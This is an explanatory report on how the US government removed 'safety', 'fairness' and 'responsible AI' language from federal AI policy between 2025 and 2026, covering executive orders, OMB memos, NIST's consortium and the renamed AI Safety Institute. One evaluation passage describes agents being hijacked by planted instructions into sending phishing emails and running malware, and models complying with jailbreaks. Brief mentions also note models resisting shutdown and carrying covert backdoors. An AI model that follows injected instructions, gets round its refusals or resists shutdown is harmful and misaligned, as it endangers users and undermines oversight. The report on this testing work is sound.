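# The Trump administration's removal of "AI safety" and "fairness" language from US AI policy

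## Safety and fairness in federal AI policy before 2025, and the revocation of Biden's order

In 2025 the US government changed much of the language it used to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In January President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the main AI order of his predecessor, Joe Biden. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards, then cut "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the agreement its research partners sign. In June the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, and in July Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing. The administration says these changes remove red tape and political agendas. Critics see them as a retreat from protecting people, especially from discrimination. Whether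 the new wording changes conduct depends on the document, though both sides sometimes assume that it does. Some of these texts bind federal agencies, while others have no binding force.

### What the words covered

"AI safety" means work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some people use the term only for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, while others also include discrimination. "AI fairness" means work to find and reduce unequal treatment of people by AI systems, for example by race, sex, age or income. "Responsible AI" is a broad label for building and using AI with attention to safety, fairness, privacy and accountability.

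NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, lists safety and fairness as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Fairness in the framework includes managing harmful bias, and the other five characteristics are reliability, security, accountability, explainability and privacy. A "safe" system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, so a hiring tool that wrongly screened out older applicants would fail on fairness, not safety. Following the framework, which NIST now plans to revise, may require little. Friedler and Selbst (2025) note in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that NIST declined to prescribe how much risk is too much, so an organization with a high tolerance for risk can apply the framework and take few steps or none.

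Biden's order had more force because it was an executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, though a later president can revoke one. Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The first of its eight opening principles is that AI must be "safe and secure", with biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure listed as pressing risks. The fourth commits AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights" and cites hiring, housing and healthcare as areas where AI had deepened discrimination.

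Biden's order covers safety and fairness in separate sections but mixes them in places. Its definition of red-teaming, the adversarial testing that developers use to find dangerous flaws, includes a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Its opening paragraph lists discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security together as results of "irresponsible use". Anyone who wanted to defend AI safety policy in 2025 while dropping the equity agenda, or the reverse, would have had to separate the two in a text that used "responsible" for both.

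On the safety side, the best-known duty fell on developers of the largest models. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. Companies had to report:

- their training plans and the security around them;
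- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to meet safety objectives.

Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Biden imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model.

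The order gave most of its equity duties to agencies. The attorney general was to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights law where AI was involved. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on nondiscrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the housing department had to explain how using tenant-screening software could break fair housing law. To address both equity and safety, Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out presidential orders, to set minimum safeguards for government AI affecting "people's rights or safety".

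### Two orders in four days

Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's Executive Order 14110, and according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025), many expected its anti-bias provisions to draw particular scrutiny. He revoked it on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. In the text published in the Federal Register (2025), Order 14110 is item (ggg) in a long list that also covers climate, immigration and health policy. The list contains 78 orders and memoranda, according to Trump's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, published by the White House. The stated purpose of the revocations concerns diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the border and "climate extremism", and Trump gave no reason specific to AI. The same list includes Executive Order 14091, Biden's 2023 order on racial equity,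 from which OMB had borrowed its definitions of "equity" and "algorithmic discrimination".

Trump set out his AI policy three days later, on January 23, in Executive Order 14179. Its purpose clause calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). The stated policy is to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his science adviser, special adviser for AI and crypto, and national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and identify actions that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed.

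Press accounts often merge the two orders, and the wording of the second makes this mistake easy. Its purpose clause states that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies", but no later section revokes anything, and the review clause refers to Order 14110 as already revoked. IoT World Today's *Trump Revokes Biden AI Policy, Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Leadership* distinguished between them, dating the revocation to Monday and the new policy to Thursday.

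"Bias" also changed meaning between Biden's order and Trump's. Executive Order 14110 used it alongside "discrimination" to refer to AI systems treating some people worse than others, while Executive Order 14179 used it to refer to opinions or agendas that someone has built into a system. A model could have one kind of bias without the other. Trump's January order neither defined "ideological bias" nor set a test for it. The July order gave a rough definition and set consequences for vendors.

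### What lapsed and what stayed

The revocation immediately ended Biden's instructions, including the one that told Commerce to collect reports from developers. The Defense Production Act remained law, but no presidential order now directed anyone to use it for this purpose. Nearly fifteen months had passed since Biden issued the order in October 2023, and most of its deadlines had run out, so agencies had already produced guidelines, reports and memos. Revoking the order did not erase these documents, which is why both January orders contain a review of them.

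Several parts of federal AI policy did not depend on Biden's Executive Order 14110. The AI Safety Institute survived the order's revocation and kept its name until June 2025. The AI Risk Management Framework and Executive Order 13960 both predated Biden's order. Trump signed 13960 in 2020, and neither he nor Biden has rescinded it. It sets principles for federal use of AI, including respect for civil rights. Two statutes also require OMB to guide agencies on AI, whoever is president: the AI in Government Act, from 2020, and the Advancing American AI Act, from 2022.

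OMB's safeguards therefore stayed in force after January 20, and Trump gave OMB 60 days from January 23 to revise them. In a March letter, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2025), asked the administration to keep them. The coalition cited Trump's own first-term directive that agencies use AI in a way that protected privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

### From "rights-impacting" to "high-impact"

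Wording with legal effect is easiest to see in the OMB memos, because agencies must follow them. In March 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10, sorted risky government AI into two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting". Both required an impact assessment, realistic testing, independent review and continued monitoring. Rights-impacting systems required additional safeguards, chiefly against discrimination. On April 3, 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, or M-25-21, replaced M-24-10. It has one category, "high-impact", and one list of safeguards.

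| | OMB, March 2024 | OMB, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety effects covered | Life and well-being, climate and environment, critical infrastructure, strategic assets | Health and safety, critical infrastructure, public safety, strategic assets |
| Rights effects covered | Civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities, including "equitable access" to housing, credit and jobs; critical government services | Civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; "access" to housing, credit and jobs; critical government services |
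| Checks for unequal results | Compare performance across demographic groups; look for data that stands in for race, age and so on | Describe data about legally protected groups; assess potential effects on civil rights |
| What agencies must mitigate | Disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that reduce equity | Adverse impacts, including possible violations of civil rights law, by "appropriate mitigations" |
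| Telling a person about an adverse AI decision | Required, with legal exceptions | No requirement |
| Choosing a human instead | Required where practicable | Only in pilot programs, "when possible" |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
| If a system does not comply | Stop using it | Stop using it |

A model that flags benefit claims as fraudulent was "rights-impacting" under the 2024 memo. The agency using it had to check whether it made more mistakes about some groups than others, reduce harmful gaps even where they were lawful, and tell claimants when the system had led to a denial. Under the 2025 memo, the same model is "high-impact." The agency must still test it, assess its effect on civil rights, monitor it and offer an appeal where appropriate, but it no longer has to tell claimants that AI was involved, which makes the appeal harder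 to use.

Protection against discrimination remained, but it narrowed toward what the law already forbids. In 2024, OMB counted AI outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect" as a source of risk. In 2025, it changed the phrase to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". OMB kept some of the older vocabulary. It cut "equity" from its list of AI risks but left "fairness" in, and it used "responsible" throughout the new memo.

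Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden memo, and Selbst, a law professor, find the continuity between the two memos more striking than the changes. The new memo keeps the definition of AI, the chief AI officers in each agency, the public inventories of AI uses and the duty to stop using noncompliant systems. It is about a third shorter, and some cuts may be simply editorial, since merging two categories made a good deal of text redundant. But Friedler and Selbst read the complete removal of the words "equity" and "bias" as a sign that OMB meant to narrow the protections.

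Friedler and Selbst worry more about what the administration takes "unlawful" to mean. In Executive Order 14281, also from April 2025, Trump declared that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution. Under that doctrine, a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if no one intended them. Friedler and Selbst call Trump's position an incorrect statement of current law and add that, for algorithms, disparate impact matters much more than intentional discrimination. That seems right, because a model can produce unequal results from correlated data even if no one designed it to consider race. If officials look only for intent, a duty to mitigate "unlawful discrimination" will cover few of the unequal results that AI systems produce.

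The practical loss is hard to measure, partly because the stricter rules had little time to work. Agencies had to meet them by December 1, 2024, though some could get extensions, and OMB replaced them four months later. The new memo gave agencies another year, until April 2026, to document their compliance. Neither memo applied to private companies' own use of AI.

### The case for revocation and the civil rights objection

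In a January 2025 fact sheet quoted by IoT World Today, the White House accused Biden of imposing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI" that would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. This overstated what Executive Order 14110 required of companies when Trump revoked it. Most of the order instructed agencies, and its direct demands on companies were largely for reports from a small number of very large developers and computing providers. The argument is stronger as a forecast. Companies could reasonably expect more requirements, because Biden had asked officials to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, urged independent regulators to consider new rules, and called for "rigorous regulation" in the order's section on civil rights.

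The complaint about the government's own use of AI was slowness. In its April memo, OMB told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and keep safeguards proportionate to risk. An accompanying fact sheet, quoted by the government technology news outlet MeriTalk, recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

Civil rights groups object that the burden has shifted to the people whom AI systems judge. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and the Labor Department have both withdrawn guidance on AI-driven discrimination since the revocation, but it gives no titles or dates. Such guidance tells employers how an agency reads the law, so withdrawing it does not change the law itself.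 An employer whose software illegally rejects applicants by race is as liable as before. But employers have less warning about which practices are illegal, and applicants have less official guidance to cite.

The civil rights statutes and the OMB safeguards remain in force, so CBCF overstates the case when it argues that the withdrawals leave documented harms "without a federal check". The harms are well documented, in some cases by the government. NIST found that many facial recognition algorithms falsely matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. In December 2025 Representative Yvette Clarke, who chairs the Congressional Black Caucus, reintroduced a bill that would ban AI systems with a disparate impact in critical areas of life and require testing before and after deployment. Unlike Biden's order, such a statute would bind private companies directly,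 and a new president could not revoke it by executive order.

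## NIST's rewritten agreement with its research partners

In early March 2025, NIST rewrote the agreement that outside organizations sign when they volunteer to do AI research with it, removing the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". Trump's January orders and OMB's April memo, by contrast, applied to federal agencies. How much the change matters depends on what the agreement requires of those who sign it.

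### What members sign

NIST announced its AI consortium in November 2023, days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. NIST (2023) invited "all organizations interested in AI safety" to help develop ways of testing AI systems, and made the consortium a core part of the new AI Safety Institute. The consortium launched with about 200 partners and grew to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST's member list includes Amazon, Boeing and Baylor College of Medicine, as well as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and Black in AI, a network of Black AI researchers.

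NIST explained at a workshop in November 2023 that every member signs the same cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. A single edit therefore applies to all of them. A CRADA is a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but federal law does not let it pay the partner, so NIST had no grant money under the agreement to withhold from members who disliked the new wording.

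NIST expects members to contribute expertise in "one or more" listed areas, along with models, data, infrastructure or meeting space. A company with expertise in measurement but none in fairness could therefore join in 2023, and a fairness specialist can still join today under a heading such as testing and evaluation. NIST mostly gains access to members' resources. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) names private benchmarks and proprietary data among the benefits of such agreements.

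### The March 2025 rewrite

NIST had posted a template of the original agreement online in December 2023. It did not publish the 2025 version, but the magazine WIRED reported its contents later in March. According to WIRED, NIST removed the three terms from the list of skills it expects of members. It also removed passages encouraging work on discriminatory model behavior, content provenance (records of where an image or text came from) and labeling synthetic content. The earlier text had singled out discrimination by gender, race, age and economic inequality, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

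NIST replaced the removed language with a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which echoes Executive Order 14179. It also asked for testing tools that would expand America's global AI position.

The old and new requests about bias concern different problems, but researchers can study both with some of the same methods. To look for discrimination, a researcher might give a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. To look for ideological bias, they might ask for two speeches that differ only in the politician's party and compare the results.

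WIRED reported that NIST deleted the three terms from its own agreement. Members could still study AI fairness and call it that, but they lost a line in a federal document showing that NIST wanted the work, which may matter when a university or company decides what to fund. Some accounts describe a broader change that sounds like a ban. Biometric Update, for example, wrote that NIST had instructed scientists "to remove all references to" the terms from their objectives.

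Researchers gave WIRED differing reactions to the new agreement. An unnamed researcher at a partner organization feared that algorithms would discriminate unchecked. Stella Biderman, who heads the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, said the administration had made its priorities clear and NIST had to rewrite the agreement for the work to continue. Biderman said the new wording protected the research, at least in part. Biometric Update quoted Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, who worried less about the wording than about "the dismantling of federal responsibility and federal funding". NIST employees expected large layoffs at the time.

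Some people were also concerned about NIST's independence. Whitford (2025) observed in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that NIST had long guarded its apolitical reputation, but that tension between science and politics was not new there.

WIRED cautioned that the effect on research was uncertain, and it still is. FedScoop noted in 2026 that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Without those records, outsiders cannot compare members' work before and after March 2025. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, so the consortium may not have been doing much before then.

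### The AI Action Plan and the unrevised framework

The next instruction about wording came in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025. The plan recommends more than 90 federal actions, and by NIST's count more than 25 of them name the agency. One recommendation is that NIST remove all mention of misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

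Most of the plan's other assignments for NIST are practical tasks rather than changes in wording, such as evaluating AI models for national security risks, writing standards for secure data centers and testing Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The plan also asks NIST to consider turning its program for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline. By March 2026, NIST was planning to release a first kit of tools and data for that program in September. NIST therefore continued to work on detecting fakes, even though the consortium's agreement no longer included the related topics of content provenance and labeling.

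The administration presents the edit to the framework as part of making AI objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a commentary saying the administration's plan sounded like top-down censorship. Censorship is only a loose description of the edit, because the framework is NIST's own advice, which a government may rewrite, and companies and researchers can still publish what NIST deletes. But many organizations use the framework to decide which risks to check for, so an omission could still affect what they check.

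NIST had not published a revised version of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan. It listed the revision among its future work in March 2026, and that summer its website still described the new version as in progress. The 2023 version remains online. It still includes fairness in its list of characteristics and describes responsible AI as technology that is "equitable and accountable".

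It is unclear how much the revision will remove, because the instruction does not mention fairness, discrimination or harmful bias. A narrow reading would remove passages such as the framework's advice to prioritize diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks, but keep the advice to check whether a system treats groups unequally. That advice could also go if "DEI" is read broadly. NIST still uses the older language elsewhere. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a companion guide on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure", according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which also carries a notice that version 1.0 is under revision.

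### The consortium returns without "Safety"

The Action Plan also directed NIST to convene the consortium. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, dropping "Safety Institute", and invited new members. NIST (2026) cited Executive Order 14179 and the Action Plan as grounds for the change. The consortium's stated purpose was now to promote "the development and use of AI". In the 2023 founding notice, NIST had referred to "safe and trustworthy" AI and its "responsible use".

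The table compares the three versions. Its 2026 entries come from NIST's public announcement, call for members and FAQ, because NIST gives the agreement itself only to qualifying applicants.

| | 2023 | March 2025 (press reports only) | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills sought | Include AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness and red-teaming | AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness removed | None of those five; security vulnerabilities, testing and governance are on the list |
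| Aim or priority | "Trustworthy" AI and its "responsible use" | "Reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" | "Innovative and secure development and use of AI" |
| Discriminatory model behavior | Work encouraged | Removed | No explicit mention; one task group has "bias effects" in its name |
| Content provenance and synthetic labels | Work encouraged | Removed | In no task group's description |
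| America's position | No such request | Testing tools to expand it | Promotion of US-developed AI |

These public documents from 2026 do not include "ideological bias", the most contested phrase of 2025. The phrase may remain in the full agreement, but NIST did not use it to recruit members. The documents mostly use "secure" and "innovative" where earlier ones used "safe" and "responsible".

The six task groups that NIST announced in May 2026 have more in common with the old consortium's work than the list of skills does. One restarts its work on chemical and biological security, which is AI safety work in the narrow sense, under a different name. Another supports a NIST program for assessing AI's risks and impacts. The remaining groups cover evaluation methods, draft testing standards, documentation, and the "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations" of language models.

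NIST runs the last group, BENGAL, with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to make language models dependable for intelligence analysis. The problems it lists are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Unequal treatment of people is not on the list, so BENGAL is not a revival of fairness research, although the group could study the subject. Misinformation remains a stated research topic even though NIST has been told to delete the word from its risk framework.

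The 2026 terms restrict what members say about the consortium, not the vocabulary they use in research. Members may describe their participation only in a fixed statement, which contains the phrase "innovative and secure". The 2023 template also had a fixed statement. NIST warns that it "will take appropriate action" if members go further, and it offers to review op-eds before publication. A member that objects to the new direction therefore cannot easily explain in public how it affects the consortium's work.

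The vocabulary changed again in the fall of 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of September 29 announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Three weeks later, probably because of the order, NIST updated its call for members, which now seeks expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology" and "Super Intelligence Governance". But the page is still titled as an invitation to the "NIST AI Consortium", and its application form asks what "AI expertise" an organization offers.

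Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that other agencies are no more consistent. In AI, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. NIST has replaced one label with another across a list of existing skills and has not announced a program to measure only superintelligent systems. Unlike the removal of "fairness", this edit therefore gives almost no indication of which research the agency wants.

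### Should "AI safety" include bias?

Researchers disagreed about the scope of "AI safety" well before the Trump administration removed the term. Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, favors a broad scope. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Oduro recounts asking NIST at the November 2023 workshop to address bias and discrimination in all of the consortium's working groups. The reasoning was that these problems come up in evaluation, red-teaming and synthetic content, so a team that leaves them to someone else will miss them.

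Some failures are problems of both safety and fairness. A medical chatbot that gives more dangerous advice to patients who write in a particular dialect endangers their health and treats them unequally. A safety test that reports only the average error rate could miss this. Oduro also argues that discrimination is among AI's best-documented harms, and that spending scarce research money elsewhere leaves people exposed to it.

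In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its scope. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute explicitly stopped focusing on bias and AI-driven disinformation. Oduro quotes the British explanation that the institute should study "the most serious risks posed by the technology". There is a reasonable case for this division of labor, because an institute with a small staff cannot do everything well. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes biologists and sometimes classified information, and comparing error rates across demographic groups does not help answer that question.

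Separate labels might also make each kind of work easier to defend politically, but the American evidence is mixed. Chemical and biological testing returned to the consortium in 2026 and fairness did not. This suggests that narrow safety work can survive without the rest, but also that fairness is easier to cut once it stands alone. And "AI safety" disappeared along with "AI fairness" in March 2025. Perhaps the association with equity hurt it, but Vice President JD Vance had already dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" that February, in a speech against heavy regulation at a Paris summit. Safety advocates who had kept their distance from the equity agenda would still have faced that objection.

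The narrowing in the United States also began before Trump returned to office. At the 2023 workshop, NIST proposed a working group on "Society and Technology", which according to Oduro became the "Safety & Security" group. Oduro calls this an early sign of the conflict between AI safety and work on harms to the public, and adds that NIST often dealt with bias inadequately even under Biden's order. This is one participant's account, and renaming a working group does not prove that anyone stopped studying discrimination. The agreement that members signed at the time still encouraged them to study it.

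## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute, and what changed in its work

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that first housed the consortium, in late 2023 to test advanced AI models. Its name has since changed twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center still evaluates models for dangerous capabilities. By late 2026, the sharper disputes were over who directs that testing and who gets to see the results.

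### Warnings in February 2025

Vance made the remark about "hand-wringing about safety" on February 11, 2025, at an international summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had focused on safety, but Vance told the Paris audience that the subject this time was opportunity. He acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain. He also promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias and censorship, a theme that returned in June when the administration renamed the institute.

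Britain dropped "safety" from its own institute's name three days after the speech, but it continued to fund tests of dangerous capabilities, on a much larger scale than the United States. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the Associated Press put the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

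Dismissals were the more immediate threat to the American institute. That February, press reports suggested NIST might fire as many as 500 recent hires. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its employees were still on probation, when the government can dismiss them most easily.

### Lutnick's statement of June 3, 2025

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the first renaming. It uses "safety" only in the institute's old name, but uses "security" throughout. Lutnick's main charge was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

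Lutnick gave no example, and the charge fits the institute poorly, since it could not regulate or censor anyone and companies were free to ignore its guidelines. The charge makes more sense as a complaint about Biden's wider policy, which included using the Defense Production Act to demand reports from AI developers. A critic could call that regulation in the name of security. The "censorship" part is harder to explain. Lutnick may have been thinking of the institute's early interest in watermarking synthetic content, which people wary of official campaigns against disinformation could see as a step toward policing speech.

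Lutnick complained that national security had served as a pretext, but he then made it the institute's main standard. American systems were to "remain secure to our national security standards", and the institute was to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

"Demonstrable" is the most consequential word in the statement because it favors risks that can be tested now. A tester can already check whether a model finds flaws in software or gives usable advice on growing a pathogen. It is much harder to show in advance that a future model would resist being shut down. But "such as" leaves the list of risks open, and staff who could produce loss of control in an experiment could fairly argue that it belongs there.

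Two of the institute's six tasks concern other countries' AI. One is to compare American and "adversary" systems and follow the international competition. The other is to look for security holes and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models, including backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". Alignment researchers worry about covert behavior in any country's advanced models, but the statement mentions it only in connection with adversaries.

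The last task, which is odd for a testing body, is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The institute therefore both looks for dangers in American models and argues against foreign rules for them. These jobs could conflict if its tests found something serious, because a foreign regulator could cite the results against it.

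### Did the work change with the name?

Within weeks of the renaming, two articles differed on how much it had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's primary role as "more or less the same", because it would still evaluate models, write voluntary guidance and serve as the industry's contact in government. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece from the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote that the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competitiveness.

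The table compares the institute's earlier work with the tasks in Lutnick's statement. Much of the first column comes from Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, which reported the aims the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described in March 2024.

| | AI Safety Institute, to June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary; OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to safety evaluations | Voluntary |
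| Model testing | In 2024, mainly biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development | "Demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples |
| Loss of human control | One of the dangers in Biden's definition of dual-use models | Not named |
| Harms to society | Watermarking, to tell synthetic content from real | Not named |
| Adversaries' AI | Not among the aims Kelly described | Comparison with US models; search for backdoors and foreign influence |
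| Work abroad | Cooperation with allied governments | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation |

FedScoop's reading holds up well for the testing of American models. Before the renaming, the institute's best-known tests were those it ran with its British counterpart in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and AI research. Neither test compared how the models treated different groups of people. In November 2024, under Biden, the institute also set up a task force with the defense, energy and homeland security departments to test models for national security risks. The institute's turn to security was therefore well under way before the renaming, and it had little fairness testing for Lutnick to cut.

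Carvao's reading fits the rest of the table better, because the institute gained a competitive and diplomatic role and lost its only stated aim concerning the public's information.

An evaluation from September 2025 shows both readings at work. The institute tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests measured security:

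- **Hijacking.** Testers gave a model a task to carry out as an agent and planted malicious instructions in the material it had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
- **Jailbreaking.** Testers made openly malicious requests, using a common trick for getting around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, and the American models with 8%.

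These are ordinary AI safety tests in the narrow sense, and the Safety Institute could have published them under its old name. The jailbreaking result is more informative because it gives both rates. The other result gives only a ratio of 12, which doesn't show whether the American agents failed often or almost never.

Other parts of the evaluation would have been unusual in 2024. The institute compared prices and found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. It also counted inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in the models' answers, and reported four times as many from DeepSeek's models as from the American ones. This tests for political slant, as the administration had just requested in its AI Action Plan, but it covers only one government's narratives, so a model could pass and still have a strong slant on American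 politics. The institute did not test whether any of the seven models treated users unequally.

So the program kept its methods but changed what it studied. It used American models mostly for comparison, and Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well be right, and a company choosing a model for an email agent would want to know the hijacking rate. But by publishing mainly on Chinese models, the program gives the public less help in judging the American models that most Americans use.

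### Advanced AI as a security matter

Trump wrote the security framing into Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. The order states that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also brings "new national security considerations". Most of its instructions are about defending computer systems. For example, it gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find and patch software flaws together. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service says the order treats AI as both an asset and an "attack vector".

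The White House still used some of the older vocabulary. Trump's order credits the administration with "accelerating responsible AI adoption", fifteen months after NIST had cut "responsible AI" from its research agreement. The order also refers to deploying the "best and most secure technology", while the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses "best and safest tech". Officials seem to have treated "secure" and "safe" as interchangeable when they addressed the public.

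The order's third section deals with testing. It works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers may volunteer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
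3. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access, so that these can strengthen their defenses first.

Biden's revoked order required developers to report their own test results, whereas Trump's framework offers officials the model itself before release, which is more useful to a tester than a report. The framework also selects models by their capabilities, which are a better guide to danger than the provisional computing-power threshold in Biden's order. But it is voluntary, and Trump's order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. It is also narrower than Biden's order, because its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control.

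The order does not mention the institute. It gives the NSA the decision on covered models and gives the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, only a consulting role on the framework. The institute has some part in testing models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It is hard to judge from outside how large that part is, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in August without publishing it.

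The institute also lost two directors in those months. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned in July, and NIST's head has filled in since. The Associated Press reported that by August members of Congress were asking why the institute had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, had by then urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support. This is some evidence that the industry did not simply want to end the testing, although a company may also prefer a friendly federal tester to fifty state regulators.

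### "Super Intelligence" and the third name

According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term until they are amended.

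The new term, "Super Intelligence", covers the same systems as "artificial intelligence" did. Trump's order uses the definition of AI in a 2020 statute: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. An email spam filter meets that definition, so it now counts as Super Intelligence in a federal report. The White House said it changed the term because today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined "artificial intelligence". That is true of the best systems, but the order applies the label to all of them. Officials will therefore need another term to discuss the risks of machines that outthink people.

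Trump came close to raising that subject in early December, when he said "Sometimes it might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful", Giella reports. He has also called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". They include California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who ordered state agencies to go on writing "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, who expects Congress to reserve the new term for models at or near that level. Wiley Rein has a more practical concern, that federal language could diverge from the terms in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programs.

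*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to draft a legal definition. The deadline was November 28. No public draft seems to have appeared by early December, when Giella's explanation of the term still relied on the September definition. Kratsios could have met the deadline privately, since the order calls for proposed legislation and recommendations, and only Congress can change the statute.

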